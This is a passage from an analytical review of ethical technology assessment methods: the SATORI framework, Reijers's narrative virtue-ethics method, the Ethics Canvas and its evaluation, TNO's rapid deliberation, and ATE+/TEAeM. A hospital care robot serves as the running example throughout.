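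This solution depends on an option that the matrix does not include, the alarm without blocking. Markus and Mentzer similarly complain that the literature gives little guidance on how to identify the alternatives to compare. Reijers and colleagues mention several possible remedies. Van de Poel has written on multiple-criteria analysis, in which designers compare options on several criteria. Cotton proposes a deliberation in which participants frame the problem, identify options, agree on criteria and appraise the options. Either method would let people consider the alarm-only option if somebody thought of it, but they would still have to decide how much each criterion matters.

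The recommendations in this area are:

- Researchers and assessors should use a convincing method for resolving value conflicts, for example reasoned balancing where no justified ranking exists.
- Methods should include a procedure for using the ethical analysis to choose between alternatives.

Both needs are real, but asking for a "convincing methodological solution" mostly restates the problem, because the article doesn't explain how to balance values or recognise a good balance. The discussion before the recommendations is stricter than the recommendations, since it calls for a justified order of values in any method that includes several. The care robot example suggests the milder recommendations are better.

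Some scholars deliberately leave out a ranking. Palm and Hansson advise users of ethical technology assessment not to derive a single recommendation from one moral theory, because different theories can support very different conclusions. Floridi and Strait describe the aim as bringing disagreements into the open. On this view, the matrix only needs to show the conflict. This is a fair defence, but the hospital still needs some further procedure to choose a setting for its robot.

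Reijers and colleagues also suggest using NEST-ethics, the catalogue of arguments from past disputes about technology, to deal with value conflicts. They class NEST-ethics as an ex ante method and value conflicts as an ex post problem, but the method can still apply because people make the same kinds of argument about planned and existing technologies. The problem is with classing value conflicts as ex post, since anyone who uses ATE to weigh the importance of different issues before a design exists will face them too. The authors qualify their suggestion by citing Brey's objection that NEST-ethics describes and predicts moral arguments but does not provide an adequate way to judge which side is right.

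### Who takes part, and who chooses the values?

Reijers and colleagues consider participation important because people hold different values, and assessors may overlook the values of people who are absent. Many methods include a step for identifying stakeholders, but few explain how to do it. Schroeder and Palmer point out that some stakeholders cannot join a discussion, which in the hospital would include patients with severe dementia. A related difficulty is that an ethicist who decides which stakeholders are relevant is already speaking for some of them, which Borning and Muller call "the problem of speaking for others".

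The review also cites Ferrari's (2010) objection, in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, that identifying stakeholders wrongly assumes separate people with isolated interests. Ferrari was mainly criticising a style of nanoethics that frames issues as risks and benefits and looks for conflicts of interest. The objection also applies quite well to the matrix, since its separate rows don't show that a nurse's workload affects how long a patient waits.

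The authors name one exception, the network approach, which selects stakeholders by their position in relation to a project's decisions. This criterion is at least explicit, but someone still has to justify it, and it could favour people who are already close to power, depending on how assessors apply it.

The second complaint is that organisers usually settle the list of values before the participants arrive. Markus and Mentzer criticise ethical impact assessment (EIA) for including values of "only a certain kind", and Borning and Muller ask who should choose the values that VSD singles out. In his dissertation, Reijers adds that many of the lists are arbitrary. For example, privacy is an "issue" in EIA and a "value" in ATE, and it is unclear how autonomy relates to freedom or dignity when all three are on the same list. He recommends grounding any list in a systematic moral theory.

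Reijers and colleagues recommend that:

- methods should justify the selection of stakeholders, for example through explicit criteria, a map of the people involved, or collaborative and democratic approaches;
- methods should avoid a top-down approach, either by letting participants shape the framework for the analysis or by borrowing from participatory design, in which designers share power with users.

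Both recommendations directly address the criticisms, and Floridi and Strait describe a method, "designing by debate", that largely follows these recommendations. Organisers map the existing rules and solutions, identify often-ignored stakeholders, hold intensive sessions to collect their views, and check and combine the results. Floridi and Strait call the method promising but resource-intensive.

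The authors do not think that participation can settle moral questions by itself, because of the distinction between "is" and "ought". If most patients on the ward accept the blocking robot, the hospital has learned something about its patients, but it does not follow that blocking them is right. They may be badly informed or afraid to complain. This argument is incomplete, however, because participants can offer moral reasons as well as facts about their preferences. Discourse ethics, one of the 35 methods, makes the approval of everyone affected a condition for a valid norm. Its supporters could reply that a hospital workshop falls far short of that ideal, but that is not the article's objection.

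This is in tension with the demand for a justified ranking of values. Ethicists who fix the ranking in advance are working top-down, but if participants choose and rank the values, their agreement does not justify the result, by the authors' own argument. Reijers's preference for a systematic theory has the same difficulty, since someone must choose the theory. The best solution is to give up the fixed ranking and keep reasoned balancing. Participants could then propose the values, and everyone, including the ethicists, would have to give reasons for preferring one value over another in a particular case. The organisers would still set the procedure, but participants would have much more freedom within it.

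### What this would mean for technology assessment

An assessment team that followed all eight recommendations would publish its reasons for inviting some groups and not others, and let the invited groups change the list of values. It would state what each forecast is based on. Engineers would look for ethical issues during ordinary design meetings and consider how each feature might change users' behaviour. In its final report, the team would compare several options, including changes to how people work as well as to the device, and defend the trade-offs behind its choice.

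However, most of the recommendations are for people who develop methods, and only the one on value conflicts mentions assessors. A team with a deadline cannot wait for better methods. The recommendations also do not address cost or secrecy. Floridi and Strait found that companies have strong reasons to avoid long consultations, which delay products and can expose confidential plans. They also found that most foresight methods do not specify who in a company should do the work.

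## What was done with the recommendations afterwards?

SATORI, the EU project behind part of the review, had its own framework ready three months before the review appeared. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published it in June 2017 as the second part of *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (CWA 17145-2). A CWA, or CEN Workshop Agreement, records what a group of interested parties agreed on and is not an official standard. Reijers, Brey, Wright and Rodrigues, four of the review's seven authors, helped to develop the framework. They had also worked on SATORI's 2016 proposal for ethical impact assessment, which appears in the agreement's bibliography. The framework is therefore not a result of the review, although the four probably had the same problems in mind when they worked on both.

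### The SATORI framework

The framework is a version of ethical impact assessment (EIA) with six steps:

1. **Threshold analysis.** While the team is writing its project proposal, someone answers nine questions, such as whether the results could harm people's rights or the environment. Each answer is a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity. If the answers reveal no ethical issues, an independent body should check them.
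2. **Plan.** The team decides whether the assessment will be small, medium or large, and chooses the staff and budget. The assessment should preferably take 1–10% of the project's budget, and at most 20%. An independent body reviews the plan and can reject it.
3. **Identification.** The assessors read ethical analyses of similar projects, then use foresight and ethical analysis to find further impacts.
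4. **Evaluation.** They judge how important and how likely each impact is, look for value conflicts and discuss the results with stakeholders.
5. **Remedies.** They propose changes to the design, or make recommendations to their own organisation, regulators or politicians.
6. **Review and audit.** An assessor from outside the EIA team agrees milestones with it at the start, checks its progress and reviews the whole process at the end.

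Unlike the older 15-step version of EIA, this one includes specific methods for finding ethical impacts and matches them to the size of the assessment. A small assessment needs little more than a search for trends in the literature and conversations with experts and stakeholders. A large one can add citizen panels, written scenarios and Delphi interviews, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds.

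However, the rule for choosing the size of an assessment has a gap. A large assessment requires at least five ethically significant uses, one of which must score 4 or 5 for severity. A project with a single use that scores 5, such as a new weapon, fits none of the three sizes.

The framework comes closest to the recommendations on value conflicts. It includes five rules of thumb:

- Fundamental values, such as autonomy, privacy and well-being, take precedence over other values.
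- If fundamental values conflict, choose the action that compromises them least.
- If the violations seem equally serious, consider which value matters more in the particular situation, and give reasons. In an airport, for example, people generally put security before privacy.
- Negotiate the conflict with stakeholders.
- Avoid the conflict by changing the design or the way people use it. A surveillance camera could automatically hide people's identities from its operators.

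The first rule would not help with the hospital robot that blocks patients at night, because well-being and autonomy are both fundamental values. Under the second rule, the hospital would compare the harm from falls with the harm from confinement. The fifth rule would encourage it to look for alternatives, such as using the alarm without the blocking. These steps cover much of what the review recommends, but the rules have no clear order. If stakeholders negotiate a solution that seriously violates someone's autonomy, the team must still decide whether the negotiation or the severity of the violation matters more.

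The framework and the review give different advice on handling uncertainty. Under the framework, assessors rate a technology's readiness on a nine-point scale, from basic principles to a system in use, and put more effort into foresight when the rating is low. For cases where nobody can meaningfully foresee the outcome, Reijers and colleagues instead recommend approaches that do not depend on speculation. The framework does take the sensible precaution of allowing a repeat of the threshold analysis during projects on emerging technologies, so that later knowledge can correct early guesses.

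The framework does less to meet the recommendations on design and participation. For design changes, it relies on the three investigations of value sensitive design (VSD) but does not address the criticisms of that method. It also reserves design changes for medium and large assessments, which is odd because a small project may be the easiest to change. Teams doing these assessments should map their stakeholders at the start, but the framework gives no criteria for choosing them. The nine questions settle most of the issues before anyone is consulted, although participants can add values later.

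### A method based on virtue ethics

Reijers responded to the recommendations by developing a new method, which takes up most of his 2019 dissertation. He wanted to base it on a systematic moral theory and compared four:

- Consequentialism judges actions by their outcomes, so it depends on forecasts that people often cannot make about an emerging technology.
- Deontology judges actions by duties and rules. Reijers considers it useful for regulation, such as data protection, but too rigid for everyday practices. A single tweet can please a friend, anger a stranger and trigger an advertisement, so he thinks no general rule about tweeting would suit every case.
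- Care ethics starts from the needs of particular people in close relationships. He finds that it offers too little on obligations to strangers and on technology in public life.
- Virtue ethics concerns the character that people develop through what they regularly do. Reijers chose it because it directs attention to daily work, such as that of engineers under pressure to increase their company's market share.

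The argument against deontology is weak. A deontologist does not need a specific rule about tweeting, since a general duty not to deceive people applies on Twitter too. Reijers also later brings duties back into his method, because he accepts that virtue ethics offers no basis for legal rules and cannot deal with evil by itself.

He also needed an account of how technology influences people. Existing theories of technological mediation mostly describe the relation between one person and one device, and Reijers objects that they neglect language and social life. Someone who has read *1984* may see a surveillance camera differently, and withdrawing cash from a machine only makes sense because society accepts money. He therefore turned to the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who studied how stories arrange characters and events into a meaningful whole. Reijers argues that technologies can do something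 similar. On this view, a fall alarm turns a patient's walk to the window into an incident that a nurse must deal with.

The method has three phases and nine stages.

| Phase | Stages |
|---|---|
| From description to interpretation | (1) Map what people do when they make, use and govern the technology; (2) gather stories about it; (3) analyse how the technology shapes these practices |
| From interpretation to evaluation | (4) Find the standards for doing each practice well; (5) find the life plans that explain why people take part in it; (6) judge whether it fits into a meaningful life as a whole |
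| From evaluation to prescription | (7) Promote the good life through mentors, an ethical oath and structured dialogue; (8) promote care and respect for others through community building, codes of conduct and expert guidance; (9) promote just institutions through civic education, legal rules and democratic decisions |

Many of these prescriptions are for professions, companies and governments. A team designing a care robot could take an oath or find a mentor, but it could not reform civic education as part of its project.

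Reijers checks his method against the eight recommendations and acknowledges that three remain largely unmet. He did not respond to the recommendation on the limits of foresight because his method does not use foresight. He also offers no procedure for choosing between alternatives and no guidance on selecting stakeholders, though he wonders whether stakeholders could volunteer or be elected instead. The SATORI framework is more useful for choosing between alternatives, but neither it nor Reijers's method solves the problem of who should take part.

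Reijers defends leaving out foresight by comparing medicine with software. If makers of medical products followed the software motto "release early, release often", some patients would probably die, and he would blame the makers' poor standards rather than the uncertainty of the future. However, one of the good medical standards he mentions is the clinical trial, which is meant to reveal a treatment's consequences before many people receive it. Good practice includes finding out what a technology is likely to do, so it still involves prediction.

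### The Ethics Canvas

Reijers also helped develop a practical tool, the Ethics Canvas, which he and four co-authors presented in 2018 in *Discussing Ethical Impacts in Research and Innovation*. They cite the review's criticism that existing methods do not fit into the daily work of researchers and designers. They argue that VSD and EIA are hard to use without ethicists or people to manage the process.

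Their model was the Business Model Canvas, a sheet divided into nine boxes, such as "key partners" and "revenue streams", that a team fills in together. Start-ups use it widely, and people can understand it without special training. The Ethics Canvas keeps the nine boxes but changes their content:

- Boxes 1 and 2 are for the individuals and groups that the technology affects.
- Boxes 3 to 6 are for changes in behaviour, relations and worldviews, and for conflicts between groups.
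- Boxes 7 and 8 are for failures of the product and problematic use of resources.
- Box 9 is for what the team can do about these problems.

A team designing the hospital robot might write "night nurses" in the second box, "less contact between nurses and patients" under relations, and "robot blocks the way during a fire" under failures.

The designers tested nine versions with more than 260 students. They wanted a team to be able to finish within 90 minutes without looking anything up, so they replaced academic terms such as "ideology" with simpler ones such as "worldviews".

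The Canvas is not really an application of the narrative method, so a classroom test of the Canvas does not test the method. Reijers explains that the team finished the Canvas before his philosophical approach was ready, so its boxes come from several other theories of technology. It serves only the second of the method's nine stages, gathering stories. It also has no box for explaining why an effect is good or bad, so it does not meet the review's demand for a normative theory.

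That test took place at Trinity College Dublin with 109 business and IT students, who had to create a new digital application as coursework. They attended a one-hour lecture on the Canvas, then spent about an hour filling in the online version in groups of three or four. Afterwards, 31 of them (28%) completed a voluntary questionnaire.

| Topic of the question | Agreed | Strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|
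| Better understanding of the project's ethical impacts | 56% | 28% |
| Wider understanding of who is affected | 44% | 29% |
| A broad overview of possible impacts | 42% | 35% |
| The impacts discussed fitted the boxes | 40% | 21% |
| An effect on the technology's design | 32% | 16% |
| Reconsidering the business model | 52% | 5% |
| Promoting the group's ethical behaviour | 35% | 40% |

The authors also report that only 21% of students disagreed that they had considered impacts that were new or previously unclear to them, and conclude that most had discussed new impacts. This does not follow, because some students may have chosen the neutral middle option on the five-point scale, and the authors do not report how many agreed.

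The authors recognise that the students who liked the exercise most may have been the most likely to respond. This matters a great deal because only 28% responded. The 48% of respondents who expected an effect on their design amount to at most 15 of the 109 students, and the views of the 78 who did not respond are unknown.

Even a full set of positive answers would be weak evidence of better design. Students can enjoy a discussion and feel that they learned something without noticing the most serious problem in their application. Those who intend to change a design may not do so, and some changes could make it worse. The test also had no comparison group, so the lecture, or simply spending an hour on ethics, might explain the results. In a stronger test, half the groups would use the Canvas and half a blank page. Judges who did not know which groups had used the Canvas could then compare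 the problems each group found and the designs it produced.

Reijers accepts that the questionnaire gives no insight into long-term effects and that professional teams should also try the Canvas.

### Rapid deliberation at TNO

The clearest use of the review by other researchers comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *A Method for Rapid Ethical Deliberation in Research and Innovation Projects*, Steen, Neef and Schaap (2021) adopt the review's three categories and say that they follow both of its recommendations on ethical design. They had the impression that colleagues found ethics abstract and slow and expected it to hinder innovation, so they borrowed from VSD, EIA, ethical parallel research and disclosive ethics to create a much shorter method.

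The procedure starts with a 30-minute meeting in which facilitators learn about a project. One or two members of the project team then attend a workshop of about an hour. They describe the project, name possible ethical issues and discuss them from four perspectives: consequences, duties and rights, virtues, and relationships. At the end, they list questions to investigate and actions to take.

Steen and colleagues tried this on four projects about policing and public safety. One team was considering a tool to assess the risk that young people would slide into organised crime. In the workshop, the team realised that its partners might disagree about whether the tool was meant to find vulnerable people and support them or to find likely offenders and arrest them. Another team, which was working on software to monitor neighbourhood watch groups on WhatsApp for early signs of trouble, realised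 that nobody had settled which police duty this would serve or whether such a group counts as a private space.

These results are better than satisfied questionnaire answers because they include specific questions that could change a project. All four teams also planned further work, in most cases a discussion with the police or other partners. But the researchers ran the workshops themselves, with colleagues who already trusted them, on projects they expected to benefit. They did not compare the workshops with ordinary project meetings or report whether the plans led to changes. They describe their study as exploratory and warn that the method could become "a shallow exercise".

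The method meets the recommendation on daily work better than the one on theory. Its four perspectives give a team more to discuss, but no way to decide which design is ethical when, for example, duties and consequences favour different choices. Steen and colleagues deliberately avoid definitive answers. They also excluded outside stakeholders from the workshops, partly because including them would raise new questions about power and whom to invite. This saved time, but it meant that neither the police nor the young people could correct the team's assumptions.

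The paper also adds to the doubts about the review's categories. It proposes using the method before, during and after a project, and notes that an evaluation at the end of a TNO project can be an early assessment for the company that develops the prototype further.

### Anticipatory technology ethics, revised

TechEthos, an EU project on neurotechnology, climate engineering and digital extended reality, revised Brey's anticipatory technology ethics (ATE). Umbrello and colleagues published the revised version, ATE+, in 2023, and *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies* (Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) describes it. In ATE+, analysts describe the technology, examine the philosophical questions behind it and identify the values at stake. They then study common stories about technology, such as "the rich get richer", and discuss them with stakeholders. Finally, they write questions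 for designers, such as who profits when a virtual reality system changes its users' behaviour.

Bhalla and colleagues combine ATE+ with EIA and futures studies in the TechEthos Anticipatory Ethics Model (TEAeM). They cite the CEN agreement but not the review, so their work is a separate response to some of the same faults. TEAeM's attention to present stories, for example, resembles the review's advice to study the promises people make today. TEAeM also includes arguments about the risks of *not* using a technology, which are easy to miss in a list of possible harms. For instance, if nobody removes carbon dioxide from the air, people and the environment may suffer more.

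TechEthos did more than most on participation. The project interviewed experts, held workshops on scenarios and played a specially designed game with members of the public in six countries to learn which values mattered to them. The advice for future users of TEAeM is less demanding. One suggestion for engaging with stakeholders is to search LinkedIn for companies that work on the technology and study their websites and videos. This would show how developers present their products, but would not reach most of the people the products affect.

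Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested or adopted TEAeM and that they do not know how effective it is. They are less careful about EIA, since they treat its adoption in the CEN agreement as support for its effectiveness, when the adoption shows only that the workshop's participants agreed on the procedure. TEAeM does include a step that would benefit the other methods, which is to study at set times whether the assessment led developers to change what they do.

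### A second canvas

The Ethics Canvas also has a successor. Berney, Hardebolle and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics-by-Design Canvas*, criticise the original for lacking a basis in ethical theory and for dealing with general negative impacts instead of guiding users towards specific ethical issues. Their canvas is for early-stage digital start-ups and uses five "ethical lenses": welfare, fairness, autonomy, privacy and sustainability. They aim to reduce "ethical blindness", a temporary inability to notice that a decision has an ethical side, which time pressure and a focus on immediate goals can make worse.

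Naming five values in the canvas makes a team less likely to overlook privacy, but the designers chose those values in advance, which is the top-down approach that the review warns against. The original Canvas leaves more to the participants, who may miss an issue that none of them knows about. A team could reduce both problems by filling in open boxes first and checking the list of values afterwards.

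Berney and colleagues developed their canvas through workshops with about 40 specialists in engineering ethics education and several hundred students. They then evaluated the final version with a sample of 26, using surveys, concept maps, feedback and observation. The results suggest that the canvas is usable, reduces ethical blindness and helps people find ways to limit ethical risks. Concept maps improve on the questionnaire in Dublin because they can show which risks people notice as well as whether they liked the exercise. The sample is small, and the team calls its evidence preliminary.
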